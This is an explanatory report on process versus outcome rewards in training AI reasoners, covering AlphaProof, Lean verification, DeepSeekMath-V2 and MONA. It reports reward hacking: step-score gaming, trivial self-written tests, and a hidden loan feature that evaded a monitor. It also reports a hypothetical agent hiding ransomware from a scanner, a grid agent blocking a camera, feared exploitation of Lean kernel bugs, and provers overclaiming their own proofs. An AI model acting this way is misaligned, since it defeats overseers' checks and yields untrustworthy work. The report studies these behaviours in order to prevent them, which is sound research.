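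Sampled and implicit scores are both based on the final answer. Nobody judges the step itself, so a step that every annotator would reject can still score well if it tends to lead to right answers. In this respect the scores are more like AlphaGo Zero's than like human approval. But like the judge who underrated move C, they undervalue a step that only a stronger solver could follow up, until the solver improves and the scores are updated. They also need an answer key, which a new research problem doesn't have.

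The newest approach is a judge that reasons in words before it scores. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) have a model think about a solution, label each step as right or wrong, and then give a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if that verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. Thinking that finds the real mistake tends to produce the right verdict, so training reinforces it.

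This table shows results on ProcessBench, where a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. All the scorers started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| How the scorer learned | Score on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| No training, only a prompt to judge the steps | 63.8 |
| Sampled completions | 61.7 |
| *AutoPSV*, with 197,000 solutions | 45.3 |
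| Implicit scores, with 197,000 solutions | 41.5 |
| Reasoning judge, with 3,200 solutions | 77.7 |

A version of the model built for longer reasoning scored 85.2 after the same training. An older 7-billion-parameter model trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5. So on this test, reasoning before the verdict seems to matter more than the source of the labels. But the test measures how well a scorer finds errors, and a good score does not guarantee that a policy will learn well from the scorer.

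The method also helped less with agents, such as models that use tools, raising accuracy in finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average. This fits the analysis by Fan and colleagues, in which rewarding correct verdicts improves step-checking only if the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. That is usually true in mathematics, but an agent can make a mistake along the way and still complete its task.

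### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its first widely used reasoning model, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Guo and colleagues gave three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the whole process. They found process reward models useful for reranking solutions and guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation and complexity. Their own model learned mathematics from rule-based checks of the final answer.

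In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found reward hacking when they trained small Qwen models on the product of the step scores from a process reward model. On a set of hard problems, the scores rose quickly while the share of right answers hardly changed. In one geometry problem, the model wrote a neat list of numbered steps, each with a description, but made a basic error and reached a wrong answer. The process reward model used in training gave such solutions an average score of 0.51, while a second one not used in training gave them 0.03.

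Adding up step scores also measures correctness poorly when one mistake ruins a solution. If each step of a 100-step solution has a 99% chance of being right, 99 steps are right on average, but all 100 are right only 37% of the time. Multiplying the scores, as Agrawal and colleagues did, avoids this problem but does not prevent the hacking.

### Step scores as a fallback

Outcome reward has its own weakness, which is that a model has nothing to learn from when all its attempts at a problem fail. This happens because GRPO, the common training algorithm, gives an attempt credit according to how much better it did than other attempts at the same problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.99⁸, or 92%. The smaller model that Agrawal and colleagues used failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one training set and on 82.9% in a harder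 one. After one round of training, these figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

The method uses step scores only for problems on which every attempt fails. It then credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step to the end, compared with the average for the group. If some attempts succeed and others fail, credit depends only on the final answers. The table gives plain averages over six mathematics tests.

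| Reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer (GRPO) | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Final answer (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% | not tested |
| Product of step scores | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Step scores on every problem, credited step by step | 21.7% | not tested |
| Step scores only when all attempts fail | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Replacing final-answer rewards with step scores made both models worse, the smaller one far worse. Using step scores as a fallback helped a little. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains across tests of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. Most of the 12% comes from one 30-problem contest, where the larger model solved three problems instead of two (10%, up from 6.67%). For the smaller model, correcting a bias in GRPO alone produced more than half of the improvement.

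According to Bao and colleagues (2026), final-answer rewards still dominate language model training, although process reward models have become important for selecting solutions and in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes automatically checkable results as the foundation of recent progress in mathematics and code. The leading companies publish little about their training, so these accounts rest mainly on open research.

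Yang and colleagues also point out that some tasks lack this foundation. A story or a long computer task may have several good outcomes, whose quality depends on taste or later consequences. For such tasks, the alternative to judging steps is usually to have a judge rate the finished work, and a model can learn to exploit that rating too. DeepSeek's decision is therefore weak evidence about research or business strategy, where the final score is no more trustworthy than the step scores.

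### When final answers contain enough information

The practical difficulties with process reward models do not settle whether step labels contain information that final results lack. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study this question in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* for a learner with a fixed collection of past attempts. They assume that each step has its own reward but that the learner is given only the total.

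Suppose each attempt takes route A or B to the same place and then route C or D from there. A followed by C earns 0.7, A followed by D earns 0.4, and B followed by C earns 0.5. Comparing the first two totals shows that C is worth 0.3 more than D, and comparing the first and third shows that A is worth 0.2 more than B. The learner can therefore predict that B followed by D will earn 0.2 without trying it. It can't tell how much of the 0.7 comes from A and how much from C, but it doesn't need to know this to choose a route.

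The general method is to find step rewards that add up to the observed totals as closely as possible, then use them as if a judge had supplied them. Jia and colleagues prove that the resulting error in a policy's estimated value is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, M the number of possible reward rules the learner considers, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how poorly the old data cover the steps the new policy takes. If the new policy takes some step in 20% of its attempts and the old data contain it in 2%, C is at least 10. To keep the error fixed, n must grow in proportion to H³ × C, so twice as many steps may require eight times as much data. That increase is large but not prohibitive, and training on step labels also needs such coverage.

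The proof depends on different attempts passing through the same situations, as the routes in the example do. In a language model, the situation is normally the whole text so far, so once two attempts differ by a word, they never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues note that coverage must then hold for whole solutions. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 50 steps, it is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as likely to write the whole solution.

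### When the signal from the final answer fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final results it takes to tell whether an early step was good or bad. Suppose a model gets each line right 90% of the time and a single wrong line ruins the solution. If 50 lines remain, a correct step leads to a right answer about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), and a wrong step never does. Seeing one success after a correct step therefore takes 194 attempts on average, or about 1.4 billion if 200 lines remain.

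Emadi's general result assumes that what follows a good step and what follows a bad step partly overlap, so that each further step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between them. The data come from a fixed policy, and the result is simply success or failure. With d steps still to go, a reliable verdict then needs at least roughly 1/(η^d × Δ²) attempts, where Δ² measures how different the two situations were right after the step. Turned around, n attempts can reach back at most

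d ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

steps from the end. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million attempts, this critical horizon is about 110 steps. If η is 0.7, it is only 32. More data help little, since doubling the number of attempts adds about 7 steps in the first case and 2 in the second.

According to Emadi, this may explain why networks trained on final answers to predict success often give nearly the same prediction for every early step. That may be the best prediction possible from the data. The remedy is to check some steps along the way. In the 50-line example, one reliable check halfway reduces the average number of attempts needed to get a signal from 194 to 14.

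The two theories agree where they overlap. In the same example, a perfect solver always reaches the last line without a mistake, but the recorded attempts do so only about 0.5% of the time, so the coverage number C is also about 194. The guarantee of Jia and colleagues still holds, but C and the amount of data required both grow exponentially with the length of the solution. Emadi likewise says that long chains of reasoning lie outside the conditions under which outcome and step labels are nearly equivalent.

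Both results describe attempts from a fixed policy, whereas reinforcement learning improves the policy as it collects new attempts. If the model in the example improves from 90% to 99% per line, it completes 50 lines without error 61% of the time and 200 lines 13% of the time, so final answers become informative again. A model that starts with short problems can therefore work up to long ones if it sometimes succeeds at each stage. The signal from an early step can also fade for the harmless reason that the model usually repairs the mistake later.

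Final-answer rewards can require far more data than step rewards even when a task is short. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, analysed learners that collect their own attempts. They prove that final results suffice, with an amount of data that again grows with H³, if some fixed mix of situations covers everything the policies under consideration might reach. But they also constructed a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on d unknown numbers, where the data needed grow roughly as d² with step rewards but exponentially in d with only the total reward.

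### Faster learning or a higher ceiling?

Jia and colleagues also prove that full-horizon training on step rewards can have the same best policy as training on the final result, however weak the judge is. This holds if the reward for each step is its exact advantage under the judge's policy, meaning how much the step changes the expected result if the judge takes over. By the performance difference lemma, these advantages add up to the learner's lead over the judge, so maximising their sum also maximises the learner's result.

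In the earlier game with moves A, B and C, the judge puts the initial chance of winning at 50%. Move B has an advantage of +10 percentage points, and no later move adds to it. Move C has an advantage of −20, but its winning follow-up raises the chance from 30% to 90%, an advantage of +60. C's total is +40, so full-horizon training finds C without anyone rescoring the first move. One-step training on the same scores would choose B. The judge still has to recognise the follow-up when it appears, and errors in the scores weaken the guarantee.

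Scoring an attempt by adding up the raw action values of its steps can select the wrong policy. An attempt with action values of 0.9 and 0.9 scores 1.8, while one with values of 0.5 and 1 scores only 1.5, even though it leads to certain success. Using advantages instead ranks the two attempts correctly.

Ideal step scores therefore change how quickly a learner reaches its best possible performance, but the final result still determines what that best is. PRIME's results fit this. Cui and colleagues report that a model trained with added implicit step scores needed only 40% as many training steps to reach the same training reward as one trained on final answers alone. Its reward at the end of the run was 6.9% higher, but a longer run on final answers might have closed that gap.

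When training is limited, how fast a model learns can determine what it learns at all. If a model would need a billion attempts to reach its first success by chance, good step scores could make the problem learnable, which in practice raises the limit on what the model can do. There is still little evidence for this in language models. On the hard problems that Agrawal and colleagues set aside, training with step scores as a fallback produced solutions that an independent scorer rated higher, but only 1.6% of the answers were right, about the same as after training on the product of step scores.

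Step scores derived from final answers can only spread the information in those answers across the steps. A human judge's opinion can add information, such as a reason to abandon an approach that no one has yet followed to the end. It can also make the best available policy worse if the judge keeps marking down steps that would have worked. In mathematics with an answer key, the possible gain has seldom been worth that risk. Where nobody can check the result for years, a learner may have little besides human judgment to learn from.

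## What did checking steps contribute to AI's results in mathematics?

An answer key is little help with a proof, because the problem usually states the result and only the steps can be right or wrong. Mathematicians can check those steps with exact checkers such as Lean, which most fields lack. These programs have confirmed AI-written proofs of famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for 167 years. People trust these proofs because they were checked exactly, but it is much less clear how far step-wise rewards helped AI to find them.

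### What Lean checks

Lean works with formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean displays a goal, which is the statement to prove, together with the facts available so far. The user applies tactics, small programs that each advance the proof by one logical step. The tactics build a complete record of the argument, and a small component called the kernel checks that it is valid, so a faulty tactic can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted.

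*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a step with a tactic that defines p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 other than 1, where n! is the product 1 × 2 × … × n. This is the decisive step in a standard proof that some prime is larger than n. Every number from 2 to n divides n!, so dividing n! + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1, and p must be larger than n. If n is 4, for example, n! + 1 is 25 and p is 5.

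Lean would also accept n! + 2 in the same definition. But that number is even whenever n is at least 2, so its smallest factor above 1 is 2, which doesn't help the proof. Both steps are valid, so Lean's check doesn't show which one solves the problem.

Even an exact checker has to be set up carefully. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that closes any goal without proving it. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) demonstrates this with the statement 2 = 2. A system rewarded for closing goals would soon learn to use "sorry", so AlphaProof's training environment rejects tactics that contain it.

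The kernel is also software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared AI agents would exploit one instead of writing the proof they were asked for. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone told it to. The usual precaution is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers. Breitner also built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

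A checker also can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. So a person still has to read the statement, but usually not the proof.

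### How AlphaProof learns which steps are promising

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean much as AlphaZero used the rules of chess. Its network reads the current goals, proposes tactics, and estimates how many more tactics the proof will take. Hubert and colleagues first trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then had it imitate 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. For practice it had about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. Training then repeats a loop:

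1. The system picks a problem and decides at random whether to try to prove or disprove it.
2. A search tries out sequences of tactics. Lean runs each tactic, and the search drops those that fail.
3. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so a proof with 12 tactics has a return of −12. If a tactic splits the goal into separate parts, only the longest part counts. With parts that need 3 and 7 more tactics, the return from that point is −7.
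4. When the search completes a proof or disproof, the network trains on it. The tactics in it become more probable, and the network's estimates move towards the true number of remaining tactics. After the fifth of 12 tactics, the correct estimate is 7.
5. The system discards failed attempts.

AlphaProof gives a reward at every step and credits each step with all the rewards that follow it. But every tactic earns −1, whether it is brilliant or pointless, so the information about which steps are promising comes entirely from finished proofs. Lean may accept 500 tactics in an attempt that runs out of time, and the network learns from none of them. AlphaProof's training is therefore closer to rewarding outcomes, with a penalty for length, than to rewarding each step according to a judge's opinion of it.

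The network's estimates guide the search. If completing the current goal is expected to take k tactics, including the one being considered, that tactic scores γ^(k−1), where γ is below 1. With γ at 0.9, for example, a tactic on a five-step path scores 0.66 and one on a twenty-step path scores 0.14. As in AlphaGo Zero, likely and rarely tried tactics get a bonus, so a low score delays a tactic without ruling it out.

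Checking each tactic as it is added still lets the search build a valid sequence in far fewer tries than writing the whole sequence at once would take. However, most valid sequences prove nothing useful. Some other systems, such as Baldur, write a whole proof at once, but they differ from AlphaProof in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of checking each step.

The progress during training shows how much depends on the learned estimates and proposals. Lean checked tactics the same way throughout training, so it can't explain the improvement alone. The final network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulations per search. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more simulations.

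With outcome rewards, a system learns nothing when all its attempts fail. AlphaProof also addresses this weakness. Its training gives priority to problems that it solves sometimes but not always. For a very hard problem, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, many of them simpler, and AlphaProof trains on these before it returns to the original. The variants give it something to learn from, as a judge's partial credit might otherwise do. The table shows how much they improve results, with computing power measured in time on one of Google's AI chips (TPUs). The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates in North America.

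| Computing power per problem | Past IMO problems solved (no geometry) | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants get. So AlphaProof was not yet superhuman, even compared with the best school students.

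### A learned grader for written proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs, then used its grades to train a prover. The grader reads a whole proof, lists the problems it finds, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

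Mathematical experts first scored a sample of AI-written proofs in this way, and the grader earned a reward of 1 − |its score − the expert's score|. If the expert gave 0.5, a grade of 0.5 earned full reward and a grade of 1 earned half. But a grader could also earn full reward by giving the right score for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the grader's reports, and trained a second model to check whether the problems in a report exist and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's score for the report. The average quality of the reports, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.

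Shao and colleagues noticed that a prover tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. They therefore asked it to assess each proof it wrote, and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The self-assessment scores well if its score matches the grader's and the problems it describes are real.

| Grader's verdict on the proof | Prover's verdict on its own proof | Reward |
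|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

Admitting a failure earns a higher reward than hiding it, and the best strategy is to find and fix the problems before submitting the proof.

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and a fixed grader would fall behind. Shao and colleagues therefore kept retraining the grader on the prover's latest work. To label a new proof without a human, they ran the grader on it many times and had the second model check every complaint, which works because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. If the second model confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no complaint in any report, the proof received a 1. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely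 in the last two rounds, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

The grader looks for faulty steps, but the prover's reward is a single score for the whole proof, with no separate credit for each step. The training signal is therefore an outcome reward.

| Competition | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems, 83.3% of points | Gold-medal level |
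| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 problems plus partial credit, 73.8% of points | Gold-medal level |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 problems plus most of the last, 118 of 120 points | Best contestant scored 90 |

Only the Putnam result beats the best human contestant, since dozens of students win IMO gold medals every year, and Putnam contestants are undergraduates. Human experts graded these proofs, which rules out that the prover had merely learned to get high scores from its automated grader. Search also contributed a lot to the results. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 reports on each, kept the best proofs, and rewrote them to address the criticism, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

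The result is the best evidence so far that a learned judge, without an exact checker, can train a system to outperform top human contestants. However, the judge was given the complete argument, so it did not need to forecast anything.

### The open problems solved in 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity (a point where smooth flow breaks down) in finite time. An internal OpenAI model produced the proof, and the company released both a written version and a formal one in Lean.

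*Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification. On this timetable, Lean confirmed an argument that the agents had already found. Lean may also have helped them test pieces along the way, but the timetable doesn't settle that or show what rewards shaped the model in training. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, announced a stronger solution in November.

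On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. An attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

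The proof passed its checks within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four of them. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages, including con-leche, then accepted the proof.

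More is public about how Alpöge and Claude searched for the proof than about how Anthropic trained the model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes choosing the line of attack, which combined two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* article that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. The same article says that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so expert guidance isn't always necessary. For the Riemann hypothesis, a human did help judge which steps were promising, but during the search, and none of these accounts connects the proof to step-wise rewards in training.

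Alpöge thinks one of Claude's steps is likely to astonish other mathematicians. The proof adapts an older argument that settles a simpler version of the hypothesis. That argument relies on multiplicity, meaning how many times over a function is zero at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The plan was to imitate multiplicity by chaining constructions called theta lifts. For a sum over the first X numbers, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, so a sum over a million numbers would use a chain of about a thousand links. Alpöge was startled by the idea at first but came to see it as inevitable.

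The result passes the highest of the three bars for "superhuman", since the entire research community had failed to find a proof, but a leading mathematician and an AI system passed it together. The accounts of training give so little detail that neither this proof nor the Navier–Stokes one can count as evidence for or against step-wise training.

### What carries over to other fields

Exact checking matters most when an argument is long. Suppose a careful reader lets through one false line in a million. A proof of 17 million lines would then contain an average of 17 false lines, and the chance of it containing none would be about 1 in 24 million. Without exact checkers, nobody would have good reason to believe an argument of that length. A long plan in biology or business can't be checked exactly, so a judge there has to keep steps few and large, or test the results along the way.

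An exact checker also means that practice problems take very little effort to supply. AlphaProof could learn as well from a mistranslated problem as from a correct one, because it could try to prove or disprove any formal statement. The misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem would still be a good exercise, even though it would be useless to a mathematician. In fields without a checker, each new exercise also needs a judge, and the judge's errors carry over into training.

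The method of *DeepSeekMath-V2* should transfer better, because it requires only experts who can grade finished work and identify its errors. Legal arguments, program designs and statistical analyses contain much of the evidence needed to judge them. In these fields too, a second model could check the judge's criticisms, and retraining could keep the judge reliable as the model it grades improves. The method would help much less with research proposals, which have no results yet.

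Outside mathematics, judges would also have nothing like Lean to catch the mistakes they share, a risk that Yang and colleagues expect to grow as feedback depends less on independent evidence. Shao and colleagues could call on experts who agree about what a valid proof is, but experts on strategy or on the quality of a research programme often disagree, and may share blind spots when they do agree.

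The hardest property of a checker to replace is that style does not affect its verdict. Lean accepts an exceptional step, however strange it looks, provided that the step follows. A human judge might well have marked down a chain of √X theta lifts as absurd. But Lean can accept such an idea only after somebody has worked it out in full detail, and someone must first decide that it deserves the effort. In AlphaProof the network's estimates guide that decision, and in the work on the Riemann hypothesis Alpöge and Claude made it. A good mathematical idea can therefore still be abandoned early if whoever directs the search finds it unpromising.

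Lean also cannot be used to check whether a theorem is worth proving. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematics keeps adding new ones, and they call mathematical taste an open research question. A new definition can be valid and still interest no one. Mathematicians may need decades to see which theorems a definition made possible and judge whether it was a good one.

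## How capable can an agent become if it is trained on one approved step at a time?

When nobody will know for years whether a step was good, a judge can only forecast how useful it will be. Farquhar and colleagues designed their one-step training method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), to train agents on such forecasts. They think it could produce strongly superhuman agents, but accept that those agents would miss excellent strategies that their judges can't understand. Their experiments tested whether MONA prevents reward hacking, not how capable it can make an agent, so estimates of that limit rest mostly on argument.

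### Forecasts in place of results

Under MONA, each step earns two scores: an immediate reward for what it achieves at once, which is often nothing until the end of the task, and the judge's approval. In situation s, training favours the step a with the highest total:

immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Suppose an agent running a small business surveys customers on Monday. The survey earns no money, but the judge expects it to be useful and gives it an approval score of 0.7. That score stays the same even if the survey leads to a large profit on Friday.

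The judge may base the forecast on almost anything, including the agent's own explanation of why the step is a good idea, but not on what the step led to. Farquhar and colleagues exclude these outcomes, though they are some of the best evidence available, to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps that would not have earned it separately.

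The MONA paper describes a hypothetical case in which developers train an agent to make money with a computer, and the agent discovers ransomware. The developers scan all outgoing code and penalise the agent if the scanner finds anything malicious. Ordinary training might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the later profit would reinforce the compression. With MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the judge sees a reason to prefer it, so the judge doesn't need to have thought of the trick in advance.

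Farquhar and colleagues formalize the argument with a diagram in which an arrow runs from each choice to everything it influences. An agent has an incentive to control something if the arrows lead from its choice, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the choice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later situation and every later reward lies on such a path. In MONA, only the current situation and the two current scores lie on one. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the judge about the current step, but no incentive to use that step to make later scores easier to win.

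Training an agent on one approved step at a time doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A series of steps that each look good may lead to a reward hack by accident, and the agent may have goals that the training never encouraged.

The idea goes back to 2014, when Christiano described "approval-directed agents". In his example, an agent called Arthur has an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which are not always the moves that win. Lindner told Filan that the MONA team also drew on work by Jonathan Uesato, and that its own contribution was more in working out how to apply the idea to agents built on language models than in the idea itself.

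### The promise and the price

The policy improvement theorem implies that a MONA agent can do better than a perfect imitator of its judge. Lindner told Filan that the aim is a significantly superhuman system that is good enough for work such as automating alignment research. Lindner didn't claim that it would match the best outcome training could achieve with a well-specified reward.

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Better oversight methods widen this area, and MONA keeps the agent inside it. The agent can still do things that no person would do, such as working faster and on a larger scale, or thinking of a new strategy and explaining it. But it loses every good strategy that experts don't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA might never find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. They also say that a MONA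 agent will earn less measured reward than an ordinary one "almost by definition", because ordinary training maximises that reward. They therefore recommend MONA for cases where nobody can trust the measured reward, and in 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time.

The length of a step also limits the agent. Lindner suggested making steps as long as possible, provided that the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up an unrecoverable plan within one. Farquhar and colleagues note that such a step might be long for a weak agent but may have to be very short for a strongly superhuman one, which could then do less between judgments.

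### Three experiments on reward hacking

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model solve short programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, and a fixed model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. It then wrote a program, which was scored by the share of those tests it passed. This score counted ten times as much as the test score. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores and differed only in whether the test-writing step also got credit for the program's score.

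Suppose careful tests score 1.0 and easy ones 0.9, and the program passes 70% of the careful tests but all of the easy ones.

| | Careful tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for the first step in ordinary training | 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.7 = 0.80 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.09 |
| Credit for the first step in MONA | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For example, it might test a counting program only on an empty list, where the right answer is 0, and then write a program that always returns 0. The model's measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score, but its programs did better on the good tests. The team trained each kind of model ten times.

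Filan asked why the MONA model didn't also write easy tests, since an easy test can be correct. Lindner thought that the scoring model scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Under MONA, that reward would have given the model no incentive to favor either easy or thorough tests, because one-step training can teach only as much foresight as the judge's scores reflect.

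The model could also cheat within the second step by writing a program that listed the expected answer to each test. MONA does not address this, so the team relied on a penalty for long programs.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. One personal characteristic, which should not affect a loan decision, predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the characteristic, then made the decision from the summary alone. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using the characteristic, although a monitor found no mention of the characteristic in the summaries. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only that characteristic, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without the characteristic,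 and the same change did not affect its score.

In the MONA version, no reward encouraged the model to put useful information in its summaries. Lindner told Filan that this did little harm because each application contained only about five to ten relevant facts and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat everything. He would expect worse decisions with long applications and short summaries, unless the judge also scored the summaries for relevance.

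The third experiment used a 4 × 4 grid where an agent could push boxes into a hole. The agent earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 per move. Farquhar and colleagues wanted it to push in only one box, so the attempt ended when a camera detected a box going in. But an agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in two.

Approval was based on a policy that pushes in one box and stops, and equalled the reward this policy could expect if it took over after the step. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because the policy would not push in a second box. The team varied how many steps of reward counted towards each step's credit, from one, which is MONA, to all 50. It also added random errors to the approval.

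With accurate approval, one-step training produced the intended behaviour, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With very noisy approval, one-step training produced an incompetent agent, but a medium horizon still worked. Lindner told Filan that horizons of about 5 to 15 steps all worked, and that the noise had done much less harm than expected. But random noise is a mild kind of error. Filan pointed out that human mistakes follow patterns, and Lindner agreed that a consistent bias could be worse, especially if judges kept it after the agent had shown them a better choice.

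None of these tasks left room for superhuman skill. The programming problems were easy for a competent programmer, the loan task had a known best score, and a computer could calculate the best policy for the grid. For the programming problems, Farquhar and colleagues told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. They had started with more realistic tasks, but language-model agents at the time rarely tried anything sensible enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

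### Six sources of approval

How capable the agent can become depends largely on how the judge decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of deciding, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the earlier game with moves A, B and C. Move C wins 90% of the time with the right follow-up, but the judge would miss that follow-up and win only 30% of the time.

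| How the judge arrives at the approval | Score for move C | What limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicts how well the judge could finish the task after this step | 30% | The judge's own skill |
| 2. Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | 30% to 90% | What the judge can foresee the agent doing |
| 3. Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Up to 90% | The predictor's foresight |
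| 4. Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and sees the result | 30% | The judge's own skill |
| 5. Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | 90%, once the agent knows the follow-up | The accuracy of the simulator |
| 6. Has the agent finish the task in reality | 90%, once the agent knows the follow-up | The limits of ordinary reinforcement learning |

Asking "would this help me finish the task?" is probably too cautious, because it requires the judge to be able to carry out the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan they could not have produced or executed. The judge should still approve a step only to the extent that they can see why it helps. If the judge gave C a high score just because the agent is a strong player, they would be trusting the agent, and the safety argument would fail.

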